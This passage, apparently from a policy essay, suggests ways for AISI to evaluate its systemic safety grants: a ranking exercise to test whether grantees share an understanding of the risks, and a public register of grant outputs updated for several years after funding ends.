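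AISI was looking for directions for larger grants, and it said it would also judge the first phase of the systemic grants by whether grantees and others came to share an understanding of systemic safety. It could publish the directions it found even if it never funds a second phase. It could test for shared understanding by asking grantees and outside officials to rank the most serious systemic risks, then checking whether they agreed more than a similar group of rejected applicants did. Agreement would be weak evidence of understanding, since people who meet regularly can come to make the same mistake.

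A public register would be a cheap first step. For each grant, the funder could list the papers, code and data, any organisation known to be using them, and anything the team had held back, with a general reason. Twenty systemic projects would fit on a few pages. If AISI updated the register for two or three years after the money ended, it could also include results that take longer to appear, such as a regulator's new guidance, which a final report written within weeks of the deadline has to leave out.
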